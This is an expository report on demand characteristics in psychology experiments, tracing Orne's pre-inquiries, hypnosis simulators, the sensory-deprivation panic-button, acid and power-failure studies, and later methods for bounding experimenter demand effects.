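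### Asking people who do not take part

Even a subject's honest guess may be a result of his behaviour rather than its cause. Orne's example was an experimenter who gives every subject a large dose of sodium amytal, a powerful sedative. They all fall asleep, and on waking they correctly say that they must have had a sleeping pill. Every subject's guess matches his behaviour, but the drug caused the sleep and the guess came afterwards.

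To avoid this, Orne asked people who had not been through the experiment. The social psychologist Henry Riecken proposed the same procedure independently. The researcher recruits people from the same population as the real subjects, shows them the room and the equipment, and reads them the instructions, but stops short of running the experiment. He then asks what they think he is trying to prove. He can also have them fill in the questionnaires or take the tests as if they had received the treatment. Orne called this a pre-inquiry or "non-experiment". It was one of his *quasi-controls*, comparison groups that show what the cues of an experiment alone would lead people to do, without the treatment itself. (People told to pretend before an experimenter who does not know they are pretending are another.)

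Because these people have done nothing yet, they cannot work out the hypothesis from their own behaviour. Their answers also come in the same form as the real data, so the researcher can compare the two directly. If they match, the real subjects could have guessed what to do, but they did not necessarily act on a guess. For example, people told to imagine they have taken three sleeping capsules will probably do badly on purpose in a test of concentration, much as people who had taken the capsules would do badly because of the drug.

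In that case the researcher can change the story and say that the capsules improve blood flow. People who only imagine taking them then have no reason to act drowsy. People who take the real drug after hearing the same story should still do badly, and their poor scores would be much better evidence that the drug works.

The psychologist Daryl Bem used the procedure in 1967 to challenge *cognitive dissonance* theory, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict and may change a belief to remove the conflict. Part of the theory's appeal was that its predictions seemed to contradict common sense. Bem described dissonance experiments in detail to people who had not been in them, and these people gave answers close to those of the real subjects. Orne agreed that this undermined the claim that nobody would have expected the results, but he did not think it explained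 why the original subjects behaved as they did.

He saw a paradox in this. If outsiders predict a result correctly, the finding looks rather trivial, and the subjects may simply have been doing what was expected. Experimenters can be fairly comfortable only when outsiders guess wrong, and even then only if the outsiders knew as much as the subjects did. A description of the experiment leaves out things that might have given subjects a hint, such as the experimenter's manner or the physical feeling of a drug starting to work.

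### A panic button in an ordinary room

Orne used both procedures to prepare his best-known experiment, which was about *sensory deprivation*, or cutting off as much as possible of what a person sees, hears and touches. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal had begun to study it in 1951. Their subjects lay on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard gauntlets that covered their hands and forearms. Elsewhere, researchers put volunteers in tank respirators or under water. Subjects in these studies reported vivid images and disorientation, could not concentrate, and often did worse on mental tests afterwards.

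Orne was bothered by published results in which hallucinations and other dramatic effects typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through a session, almost regardless of its length. That meant a little over five hours into an eight-hour study, but two weeks into a three-week one. The lack of stimulation could not easily explain such a difference in timing.

Orne interviewed people who had taken part in sensory deprivation studies and learned that they had known what sort of behaviour was expected. He and two colleagues then ran a pre-inquiry, in which people's guesses about how they would respond were remarkably like the real data. People could therefore tell from the cues what was expected. To find out whether the cues could also produce the symptoms, Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) kept the cues but left out the deprivation.

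Twenty male students aged 18 to 25 took part in a study of "meaning deprivation" at a psychiatric hospital. They were paid two dollars an hour and assigned alternately to two groups of ten. Each spent four hours alone in the same small room without being told how long it would last. The room was well lit and had two comfortable chairs, a desk, iced water, a sandwich and about 2,000 sheets of numbers to add if they wanted something to do. Subjects could hear footsteps, cars and birdsong, and could move about as they liked.

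An experimenter in a white coat met the men in the experimental group and asked whether they had ever had dizzy or fainting spells. A tray of drugs and medical instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" was in plain view. The men signed a form releasing the hospital from legal responsibility, and the experimenter told them that a doctor was nearby. They could get out of the room by pressing a red button inside labelled "Emergency Alarm", and he told them not to hesitate to use it if things became difficult.

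With the control group, the experimenter wore ordinary business clothes and was less formal. He told these men that they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment, described the goggles and gauntlets that other subjects wore, and said he needed to know the effect of simply being left alone. They had no emergency tray or button and could knock on the window if they wanted to leave. He asked both groups to report any hallucinations or disorientation and told them that such experiences were not unusual.

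Before and after the four hours, the men took tests that earlier researchers had used to show the effects of deprivation. For example, they traced a star while looking in a mirror, drew a figure they could not see, and watched a turning spiral, then said how long a stationary one seemed to move. The ten tests, one of them given only afterwards, yielded 14 scores. On 13 of the 14, the groups differed in the direction expected from real deprivation. Six of the differences were statistically significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard by which chance alone would produce one or two. When Orne and Scheibe combined all 14 scores, the probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.001.

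The experimental group also reported more symptoms. One man said that the walls were starting to waver, and others saw coloured spots or found that the numbers on the sheets blurred into inkblots. Most of these experiences were mild, but one man pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons. After the first hour, the men in this group typically became restless, did fewer sums, complained and gave the impression of "almost being tortured". The controls mostly sat quietly and did some adding, though one who was upset knocked on the window three minutes before the four hours were up.

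The experiment was small, and the experimenter knew which group each man was in because he dressed differently for each group. This matters most for his impressions of how the men behaved. The control group also had expectations, because a man who is told he is a control has reason to think that little will happen to him. The difference between the groups may therefore come partly from the panic button and partly from this reassurance.

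In the sum at the beginning of this report, the treatment term is zero, because both groups sat in the same room for the same time. If we set aside chance and the experimenter's own bias, the whole difference between the groups comes from the cues. So if an ordinary deprivation study also used release forms and a panic button, it is hard to attribute the symptoms to deprivation alone. But Orne and Scheibe said that their data were no evidence about the effects of real deprivation, which could still cause many of the symptoms. Myers, Murphy and Smith, in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, reported that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle affected many aspects of behaviour, though the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides the isolation.

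The experiment also doesn't show that the men were being polite. Orne and Scheibe thought the men had really been uncomfortable. If so, the effect came from suggestion rather than a wish to please the experimenter. We can't tell which from the test scores, since a man may trace a star badly because he is distressed or because he thinks he should.

Removing the panic button from a real deprivation study would not remove all the cues, because people would also infer from the goggles and gauntlets that something strange is supposed to happen. Orne and Scheibe proposed keeping the full deprivation and giving different groups different reasons for it. Researchers went on using panic buttons. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a later study that used one. In that study, people prone to hallucinations reported much more distortion after deprivation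 than others did. Both groups reported more hallucinations and paranoid thoughts than before, and the button could have contributed to the increase.

### Guessing the hypothesis and acting on it

In the first study where Orne used the idea of demand characteristics, an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. They may have been acting on the hypothesis, or they may have worked it out from noticing the effect, as with the sleeping pill. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to tell subjects the hypothesis before they start.

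In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner had a confederate tell the 100 participants what the study was supposedly testing before it began. The participants then did a task on which they could either support or contradict that hypothesis. They tended to support it, as Orne's picture of the helpful subject predicts, but how far they did so depended on their attitudes to the experiment or the experimenter and on other personal differences. Corneille and Lush point out the less expected result that participants who cared more about being seen in a good light were less likely to go along with the hypothesis. Perhaps they thought that a good subject should not be swayed by hearing the hypothesis.

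Corneille and Lush also report that when interviewed afterwards, no participant admitted knowing the hypothesis, although a confederate had told it to all of them. An experimenter who relied on these interviews would have concluded that everyone was naive. Some participants may have forgotten or disbelieved what they heard. Others may have kept quiet because they thought subjects were not supposed to know, as in Orne's pact of ignorance.

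Questionnaires have the same problem. *The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) describes four statements that participants rate after a study. One of them, according to Rubin's website, is "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Such statements are quick to rate and do not give the hypothesis away. In published studies that used the scale, participants tended not to be particularly aware of the hypothesis. That is somewhat reassuring, but the scale measures how much people think they knew, so someone who is confident in a wrong guess will score high. It will also miss people who knew but would rather not say so, and Nichols and Maner's interviews make it hard to assume that such people are rare.

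A subject who honestly tells an interviewer that he had guessed the experiment's purpose before responding still had to choose whether to act on the guess. Page (1969) made this point about experiments on attitude conditioning, which were supposed to make people like or dislike meaningless syllables. Subjects who saw the purpose had to decide whether to cooperate or resist, and most cooperated. Two earlier studies had found that some subjects gave the syllables the most extreme ratings possible while the rest seemed unaffected. We would expect this pattern if a few people had understood what the experimenter wanted and supplied it, whereas gradual learning should have produced more ratings in between.

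In other studies, knowing the purpose made little difference. Calder (1970), in *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject*, made a hypothesis easy to guess and tried to vary how suspicious the subjects were. Performance was not biased among the subjects who should have been most suspicious. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants shared out money, judged a moral dilemma or reported their attitudes to a group. When participants were told the hypothesis, their beliefs about the study's purpose changed, but the researchers found no evidence of a change in their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. This result may not hold in a laboratory, because people who never meet the experimenter may feel less need to please him.

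*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. But the expected range for a new result runs from 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis to 0.89 in its favour. So if an experimenter learns that subjects guessed the hypothesis, they can't correct the result by subtracting a standard amount, or be sure in which direction the guess moved it.

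The interview may also lead some subjects to claim they saw through the study, because the questions suggest that there was something to see through. This would explain why, in several studies, people who said they had been suspicious behaved as if the deception had worked. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this idea and did not find support for it. If these people really were suspicious, they responded as intended despite their doubts. Excluding them, as researchers sometimes do, could then discard good data while keeping any subjects who knew the hypothesis and didn't say so.

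## Comparing subjects with people told to pretend

In the 1950s, Orne tested whether subjects act on what they think a hypnotist expects. He gave students a false idea about hypnosis, then checked whether they acted on it under hypnosis, which was a more direct test than interviewing them.

Orne (1959), in *The nature of hypnosis*, wanted a plausible-sounding sign that nobody had reported in hypnotized people. He chose catalepsy, familiar from Charcot's patients, but only in the dominant hand, while the other hand stayed limp. This choice also meant that a hypnotist who did not know which hand a subject wrote with could not hint at which one should stiffen.

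Two sections of a psychology course at Boston University heard nearly the same lecture and watched the same three people under hypnosis, but only one section saw them show the false sign, catalepsy (stiffness) of the dominant hand. Volunteers from both sections were later hypnotized, most about a month after the lecture, by an experimenter who did not know which lecture each had heard. Five of the nine who had seen the false sign showed it themselves. None of the other nine did, though three had catalepsy in both hands, probably because the repeated testing suggested it.

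Delboeuf took a few hours to train one subject to show Charcot's stages, whereas these students picked up a symptom from a single demonstration. Nothing suggests that they were faking. But the method worked only because Orne knew which idea he had given them. Usually an experimenter doesn't know what subjects have learned from films, friends or his own tone of voice. Orne therefore began putting people who were not hypnotized through the same procedure, telling them to use any cues they could find to pass as hypnotized.

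### Fooling the hypnotist

Most authorities believed that nobody could fake hypnosis in front of an expert, and Orne's first attempts seemed to confirm this. The people he asked to pretend smiled, made only half-hearted efforts at anything uncomfortable, and kept asking how they were doing. But they knew that Orne knew they were faking, so they couldn't have fooled him however well they acted. Orne then had a colleague ask people to fool him, without telling Orne who they were.

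He first used these pretenders to check an experiment that Ashley, Harper and Runyon had published in 1951. The researchers had given hypnotized people a false life history, either rich or poor, then made them forget it and given them the other one. The subjects judged coins to be larger in the "poor" state than in the "rich" one, and the researchers concluded that people's wants and values affect what they see.

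Orne suspected that the subjects had worked out what the researchers expected. He repeated the experiment with seven hypnotized students and eleven pretenders. On average, both groups judged the coins largest when "poor" and smallest when "rich", and he could hardly tell their results apart. The pretenders had not forgotten anything and did not feel poor, so cues about what the researchers expected were enough to produce the result.

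Two judges also read the interview transcripts, without seeing the coin judgements, and rated what each subject had thought the hypothesis was. Twelve subjects had made the coins significantly larger when "poor", and both judges thought all twelve had recognized this as the hypothesis. The pretenders said they had tried to second-guess the experimenter. The hypnotized subjects had also noticed what he expected but denied that it had influenced them.

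Orne (1971) set out the full procedure in *The simulation of hypnosis* because other researchers who used the method had changed important details. Researchers first look for people who do not respond to hypnosis. Candidates must score below 4 out of 12 on both a group test and a later individual one. Hypnotists then try hard to hypnotize them in two more sessions, adapting their technique to each person. The researchers do not tell candidates that they are looking for unresponsive people, since candidates who knew this might stop trying to respond.

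Just before the experimental session, one investigator tells each of these people to convince a second investigator, the hypnotist, that he is an excellent hypnotic subject. The hypnotist knows that some subjects are pretending but not which ones. The first investigator adds that intelligent people have managed this before, and that the hypnotist will stop at once if he catches on, so a simulator who thinks he has blundered should carry on. The investigator gives no coaching. If a simulator asks how fast a hypnotized person moves, the answer is that he must work it out. (The warning about stopping was not quite true. A hypnotist who saw through someone quietly shortened the session to spare his feelings, and the researchers left out his results.)

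The hypnotist then treats everyone alike, as far as he can, because he doesn't know which subjects are simulating. He must not find out until the last subject has finished, or he may guess that after two hypnotized subjects the next is probably a simulator. He would also find it hard to hide what he knew. Orne cites an experiment by Troffer and Tart in which judges easily recognized the tone of voice that hypnotists used with hypnotized people.

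The hypnotized subjects go through the same session without knowing about the simulators, since Orne thought the knowledge would make them doubt their own responses. Afterward, the first investigator interviews each simulator alone. Occasionally one reports a real effect, such as trying to bend his arm and finding that he couldn't, and the researchers exclude him. They then compare the behavior of the remaining simulators with that of the hypnotized subjects.

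Orne based the design on drug trials, in which some patients receive an inactive pill and the doctor doesn't know which ones. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because patients in a trial don't know what they are getting, whereas a simulator knows he is pretending.

### Reading the comparison

Suppose a hypnotist tells hypnotized subjects and simulators that the room is freezing, and an observer records how they react.

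| | Most simulators do it | Hardly any simulators do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most hypnotized subjects do it** | *Shivering.* The cues are enough to produce it. The hypnotized subjects may be acting on the cues, or they may feel cold. | *Goose pimples.* The cues alone do not explain it, unless the difference comes from how the researchers chose or instructed the simulators. |
| **Hardly any hypnotized subjects do it** | *Asking for a coat.* People expect it of a hypnotized person, but the hypnotized subjects are not simply doing what people expect. | *Leaving the room.* Neither the cues nor hypnosis produces it here. |

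Readers of such experiments have often misinterpreted the top left cell. Two groups can behave alike for different reasons, so the likeness doesn't show that both were pretending or that both were hypnotised. According to Orne, sceptics concluded from it that hypnosis must be simulation, and believers concluded that the simulators must have gone into hypnosis.

Hypnotists had long considered insensitivity to pain the best way to tell whether someone was faking hypnosis. Orne tested hypnotized subjects and simulators by pressing his thumbnail into their fingers, giving them electric shocks and holding a lit match under a finger long enough to hurt but not to blister. None of these tests clearly separated the two groups, and the simulators flinched less at the shocks than the hypnotized subjects did. In interviews afterwards, the simulators described pain and considerable anxiety, while the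 hypnotized subjects reported little or no discomfort. This suggests that their experiences were very different, but the only evidence that the hypnotized subjects felt so little discomfort is their own reports.

Experience did not help Orne much either. In 1959 he reported that he could pick out most of the simulators, but with about 20% error and little confidence. In 1971 he wrote that he had at first done no better than chance. When he watched colleagues hypnotize people he knew were faking, he saw the fakers make a dozen or so blatant mistakes and could not understand how his colleagues missed them. But when he was the hypnotist again and didn't know who was faking, he couldn't use these mistakes to tell the groups apart. Moll's list of an impostor's habits could easily have had the same fault.

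### Snakes and acid

Later researchers tested hypnotized people with more alarming props than the pasteboard dagger that Delboeuf described. In 1939, Rowland asked four hypnotized people to pick up a rattlesnake, and three reached for it, though invisible glass protected at least the first of them. Two others threw what they had been told was concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face. Rowland also asked 42 people who were not hypnotized to pick up the snake, and all but one were badly frightened and would not go near its box. In 1952, Young reported that seven of eight hypnotized subjects carried out similar acts, which they shrank from when awake.

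Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, noticed that neither researcher had put the same pressure on people who were awake. They repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with six hypnotized students and six simulators. The hypnotist asked each student to pick up a venomous red-bellied black snake, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with his bare hand, and to throw the acid at an assistant. A sheet of glass came down silently in front of the snake. The acid with the coin in it was real, but the student put his hand in soapy water immediately afterwards, and the hypnotist swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before asking him to throw it.

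Five of the six hypnotized students attempted all three acts. The hypnotist had first shown the sixth a harmless lizard, which upset her so much that she could not continue. All six simulators attempted all three acts. They seemed more hesitant about the snake but threw the liquid more violently, and some threw the container as well. The assistant who made these observations knew who was simulating, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

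Simulators might take unusual risks because they want to fool the hypnotist. To check this, Orne and Evans tested six more students who were neither hypnotized nor pretending, and the experimenter acted as if he expected them to cooperate. Five of them attempted both acid tasks, although two of the five refused to touch the snake. With another six students, the experimenter acted as if he expected them to refuse. Three of these tried to pick up the snake, but only one took out the coin and threw the acid. On the acid tasks, the experimenter's manner seems to have mattered more than hypnosis.

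Nearly all the students who attempted the acts said afterwards they had felt safe, because responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. They thought someone had removed the snake's venom or fangs, or that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. University staff whom the researchers asked informally refused even to take out the coin.

Six students per group is enough for the main conclusion, since even one simulator who puts his hand into acid shows that a person can do it without hypnosis. Six is far too few to show that hypnosis makes no difference to how often people comply. Because every simulator complied, hypnosis could not have raised the rate. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether a hypnotist could make someone commit a real crime. They doubted that a laboratory could ever answer that question, because subjects trust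 the experimenter not to let them do real harm.

### When the hypnotist disappears

If subjects are performing for the hypnotist, they should stop once he has gone. Dorcus, Brintnall and Case tested this in 1941 by having a secretary remind the hypnotist of an appointment, and he then left without a word. Twenty hypnotized subjects stayed in the room for about 28 minutes on average, and 25 people who had only been relaxing stayed for about 20. But nobody checked whether the participants believed the hypnotist had really been called away.

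Evans and Orne used a tape recording as the hypnotist and cut it off with a fake power failure. In the first version of the experiment, five of the six simulators kept pretending for the whole half hour. The simulators suspected that someone was watching, and they had reason to. The room had a conspicuous one-way screen, and the ceiling light stayed on and a recording machine kept humming after the desk lamp and tape recorder went off.

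For the second version, Evans and Orne replaced the screen with a silk-screen picture over a hole in the wall. The hypnotized subjects were told that they were at a concert, that they should tap a foot to the music, and that one arm was stuck to the chair. Just afterwards, all the lights and machines in the room went off together, and the hall was dark too. The experimenter, a medical student who did not know which subjects were simulating, flicked the switch, muttered about the fuse and hurried out. Researchers then watched the subjects for 40 minutes by the light from the window.

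This time, five of the six simulators stopped pretending and opened their eyes within seconds of the experimenter leaving, while five of the six hypnotized subjects stayed as they were for several minutes. On average, the hypnotized group stopped tapping after 10.7 minutes, opened their eyes after 16.5 and moved the "stuck" arm after 19.2. When the power returned and the simulators heard footsteps, they put the arm back on the chair, shut their eyes and started tapping again. The hypnotized subjects generally just gave the experimenter a puzzled look.

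The simulators tried to look as if they had stayed in a trance for at least 40 minutes, so they evidently thought a hypnotized person would. The hypnotized subjects came out sooner than that, but much later than people who were only acting. Evans and Orne therefore argued that neither an audience nor shared beliefs about hypnosis could explain the hypnotized subjects' behavior, and that hypnosis involves some change in a person's state of consciousness.

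The result makes deliberate faking unlikely. It is weaker evidence against milder explanations, because the experiment had no group who were merely relaxed, with their eyes closed, when the tape stopped. Such people would have had no pretence to drop and might also have sat still for a while, as the relaxing subjects did in 1941. The change in the simulators' behaviour is perhaps the more useful finding. They kept up the act in the first version, which showed the researchers that the deception was poor. Nothing in the hypnotized subjects' behaviour would have revealed this.

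### A cue from the secretary

Researchers can also test whether people respond when the hypnotist isn't there by using *post-hypnotic suggestions*, which are instructions to do something after waking. In 1954, Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotized subjects to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". After they woke, a colleague came in and chatted as if the experiment were over. Nine subjects who had responded earlier now ignored the word, and seven of them started scratching again when Fisher implied that the experiment had resumed.

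This looks like an attempt to please the experimenter, but Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968) pointed out in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting* that Fisher had set no time limit. His subjects could reasonably have assumed that he wanted them to scratch only while the experiment lasted. Orne and his colleagues therefore told subjects that for the next 48 hours they would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". The subjects knew they would return the next day, so the instruction made sense.

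The important test took place in the waiting room, where the secretary used the word twice as each subject was leaving, while she confirmed the next appointment and arranged payment, and once more when he arrived the next day. Of the 17 hypnotized subjects, 5 responded to her on both days. None of the 14 simulators did, although 3 responded on the first day only, 2 of them because they thought someone might be watching. The probability of such a difference by chance was 0.043.

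The simulators were still interested in the task. When the hypnotist casually used the word in the corridor a few moments after the secretary's second-day test, all but one touched their foreheads. Many of the hypnotized subjects did not respond to him there. The simulators were apparently watching for the hypnotist's cues and did not think the secretary's counted.

The results call for caution because the secretary knew which group some subjects belonged to, and she alone recorded the responses, after each subject had left. She was in the same building as the laboratory, so the study did not test what subjects do at home. Of the 17 hypnotized subjects, 12 did not respond to her on both days. Orne and colleagues accepted that expectations still mattered. When the hypnotist used the word just before cancelling the suggestion, hardly anyone in either group responded.

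The study also lacked a group of people who were asked, without hypnosis, to touch their forehead for two days. A simulator promises only to fool the hypnotist, but someone who agrees to a request may feel bound to carry it out even when nobody is checking. Without that group, we can't tell whether the five subjects were responding automatically or were unusually conscientious.

### Doing less than people who are simply asked

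Other experiments included people who were simply asked to do the task, and some found that these people complied better than the hypnotized subjects. *Hypnosis, state or role* (Orne, 1972) describes one by Damaser, who gave easily hypnotized people 100 postcards to post to the laboratory, one a day. One group received the instruction only as a post-hypnotic suggestion, a second received the suggestion and then an ordinary request after waking, and a third received only the request. The groups asked while awake sent significantly more cards than the group given only the suggestion.

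Around 1930, Kellogg and Patten told people to read poetry faster on even-numbered pages than on odd ones, giving some a post-hypnotic suggestion and others an ordinary request. The effect of the suggestion soon wore off, but people who received the ordinary request kept it up for many weeks. In 1937, Young told hypnotized adults that they were children again and gave them the Binet intelligence test. People who were not hypnotized imitated a child's performance better.

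Orne argued that a wish to play the hypnotized subject could not explain these results. Most people believe that hypnosis is a powerful way of controlling behaviour, so someone playing the part ought to send a card every day. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that hypnotized people will do anything to oblige, but an obliging subject may also believe that a suggestion is supposed to work by itself. If he feels no urge to post a card, he may conclude that the suggestion has worn off, whereas a person who has agreed to a request has to remember it. The shortfall is also inconsistent. In a later postcard experiment that included simulators, people who were simply asked sent as many cards as hypnotized subjects, who sent more than the simulators.

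### Are the two groups comparable?

In 1963, Austin, Perry, Sutcliffe and Yeomans objected that the hypnotized subjects and the simulators came from different populations, since the hypnotized subjects responded easily to hypnosis and the simulators hardly at all. Any difference between the groups might therefore have existed before the experiment began. Austin and colleagues proposed using highly hypnotizable people as simulators instead.

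Orne replied that people who respond to hypnosis make ambiguous simulators. They could not always tell whether they were pretending or hypnotized, and some took the instructions as a hint to enter hypnosis and deny it. If they behaved like the hypnotized group, both groups might have been hypnotized, and if they behaved differently, they might just have misunderstood the task. This is a good reason to choose unresponsive people as simulators, but it doesn't answer the objection. In the power-failure study, the subjects came from the top and bottom 5% of scores, and people that far apart may differ in more than their response to hypnosis.

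A second difficulty is that the two groups have different tasks. The simulator has to work out how an excellent subject would behave while guarding against tricks, whereas the hypnotized subject only has to respond. This matters for a difference that Orne considered especially important in 1959. While a subject's eyes were closed, an assistant who had been sitting in view moved quietly behind him. The hypnotist then suggested that the subject could see the assistant still in the chair and, when he seemed to accept this, asked him to turn round and say who was behind him. The hypnotized subjects almost always said they saw the assistant in both places, and some explained it as "mirrors" or a trick. Only 2 of about 30 simulators claimed to see him in both places.

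Orne called this tolerance of contradictions *trance logic* and thought it one of the main features of hypnosis. But the simulators had a sensible reason for their answer, because the hypnotist had told them that the assistant was in the chair and they concluded that they must not see or recognize him anywhere else. Orne had noticed elsewhere that simulators avoid committing themselves. He attributed their hesitation over inventing a rich or poor life story to the strain of pretending, not to the absence of hypnosis. The same caution could explain why they would not recognize the assistant.

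Orne accepted that simulators are not an ordinary control group. In 1972 he called them a special treatment group that allows only limited inferences, mainly about which cues were available and whether a deception worked. On that view, the coin and acid experiments are largely unaffected by both objections, because their conclusions depend on what simulators managed to do rather than on a difference between the groups. The objections matter more for the waiting-room and power-failure studies, since Orne and his colleagues used differences between the groups to argue that hypnosis is more than compliance or playing a part.

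The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, whose theory treats hypnosis as playing the role of a hypnotized person, could accept even those differences. He allowed that people may play the role without being conscious of it, and someone that absorbed would not necessarily stop when the lights went out. Orne conceded that experiments cannot easily distinguish this version of the theory from the view that hypnosis is an altered state.

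## Raising and lowering the pressure to please

Simulators can show what the cues in an experiment suggest, but they differ from real subjects in how they respond to hypnosis and in what they are trying to do. An experimenter can avoid both problems by randomly assigning ordinary participants from one pool to different amounts of pressure and measuring how much their answers change. If heavy pressure hardly changes the answers, the lighter pressure of a normal session probably hasn't changed them much either.

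### Asking for more and asking for less

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this idea into a formal method. Everyone does the same task, but the researchers add a sentence to the instructions. In an investment game, some participants read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". (The odd phrasing keeps the researchers honest. The instructions include the announcement itself, so they really do expect each group to lean the way it says.)

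The two groups' average answers mark the ends of a range. The method assumes that, compared with hearing nothing, hearing "more" does not lower the average answer and hearing "less" does not raise it. It also assumes that the answer people would give if they were not trying to please anyone lies within the range.

Here is an invented example, in which a treatment seems to raise scores by 10 points:

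| | "We expect less" | No announcement | "We expect more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Treated group | 47 | 50 | 54 |

If the assumptions hold, the control group's score without any pressure is somewhere between 38 and 43, and the treated group's is between 47 and 54. The real effect is smallest if the treated score is really 47 and the control score really 43, and largest if they are 54 and 38:

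**(treated, low) − (control, high) ≤ real effect ≤ (treated, high) − (control, low)**

That gives a lower limit of 47 − 43 = 4 and an upper limit of 54 − 38 = 16. In the two-term sum from the beginning of this report, the observed 10 points could be a real effect of 4 that hidden cues exaggerated by 6, or a real effect of 16 that hidden cues reduced by 6. The real effect could not be 0, so pressure alone cannot explain the result. If the treated group had moved between 42 and 58, the lower limit would have been −1, and the researcher could not have ruled out pressure as the only cause.

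These limits allow for the worst case, in which hidden cues push the two groups in opposite directions. A researcher who thinks the announcement is convincing enough to replace people's earlier guesses can instead make the same announcement to both groups. In the example, the treatment effect is then 54 − 43 = 11 points when everyone hears "more" and 47 − 38 = 9 points when everyone hears "less". The two estimates differ because the treated group responds slightly more strongly to the announcements (a gap of 7 points against 5), but averaging them roughly cancels this out and gives 10 points.

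### How the limits can miss

The second assumption is harder to defend. Nobody can observe what people would do without any pressure, so nobody can check directly that it lies within the range. De Quidt and colleagues worked out when the assumption should hold, using a model in which a participant combines the announcement with what he has already guessed.

Let his belief about the experimenter's wishes run from −1 (certain that she wants a low answer) to 1 (certain that she wants a high one), with 0 for no idea. If the cues in the study have brought him to *b*, and he gives the announcement a weight of *c* between 0 and 1, then his new belief is

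**(b + c) / (1 + bc)** after "more", and **(b − c) / (1 − bc)** after "less".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cues have brought him to 0.4. If the announcement has a weight of 0.6, "less" takes him to about −0.26 and "more" to about 0.81. He leans low in one case and high in the other, so his unpressured answer is in between. But if the weight is only 0.2, "less" takes him to 0.22 and "more" to 0.56. He then answers too high whichever announcement he reads, and the range between his answers misses the true value. The announcement therefore has to be stronger evidence of the experimenter's wishes than the hidden cues are, but not much stronger, because that makes the range needlessly wide. It also has to be believable, and participants who are used to deception in experiments may ignore it.

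People who deliberately do the opposite of what the experimenter wants would also undermine the method. To find out how common they are, the researchers had people play a game once normally and once after a strongly worded request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their answer and 5% moved the other way. The last group is too small to distort the limits much, at least in the two games they tested.

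### How far people moved

The researchers tried the method online with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. These included the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money with another, and the trust game, in which the second player decides how much to return to someone who has sent them money. When the announcement only stated an expectation, the average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. In most tasks, the researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero. The largest gap was 0.29, for the second player in the trust game.

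Next they tried a stronger wording, such as "You will do us a favor if you give more". They adapted it from a 1985 bargaining experiment that asked players to do the researchers a favour by maximizing their winnings. Critics said that request was itself a source of pressure. The gap now averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across the tasks.

When people were questioned afterwards, the two wordings turned out to have shifted their guesses about the researchers' aim by similar amounts. Yet their responses moved more than four times as far towards that aim when they were asked for a favour. Under the model, this happened because the request made them more certain of the aim. The questions offered only two possible answers, so they could not measure certainty, and the word "favor" may instead have made people more willing to help. If so, a dry statement of what the researchers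 expect may create less pressure than a friendly experimenter who is plainly hoping for a result.

The researchers applied this method to a treatment effect using a dull task, in which participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. Some earned one cent per 100 points, while others knew that their score would not affect their pay. Payment increased effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the mild announcements, and by between 0.23 and 1.21 with the request for a favour. Even the wider range is entirely above zero, so people worked harder for the money, and not just because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

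The researchers also estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to participants as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the piece rate. The evidence is mixed on whether people become less obliging when it costs them money. In the key-pressing task, unpaid participants responded to the request for a favour about 3.5 times as strongly as paid ones. In the other tasks that tested this, people responded about equally whether they were playing for real or imaginary money. The sums were small, so higher stakes might have made a difference.

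### Paying people to confirm the hypothesis

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested more directly whether a study's result changes if the participants know what it is supposed to show. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and said whether they would allow it. The article emphasized free speech in one version but not in the other. Another experiment tested whether Americans prefer news from an outlet that favours their own party. The others were about war against democracies, welfare for people who seem lazy or unlucky, and job applicants with stereotypically white or Black names.

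Before each experiment, the researchers told some people nothing about its purpose. Depending on the survey, they gave others a hint, a plain statement of the hypothesis, or one of two opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible reason. They then compared the treatment effect among those given information with the effect among those given none.

The information changed what people thought the study was about. Without it, a third picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. A plain statement of the hypothesis raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs, and by 19 in another. But the treatment effects stayed about the same. The closest to an exception came in the first experiment on news, where people who knew the hypothesis became slightly less likely to confirm it, but this did not recur when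 the researchers repeated the experiment.

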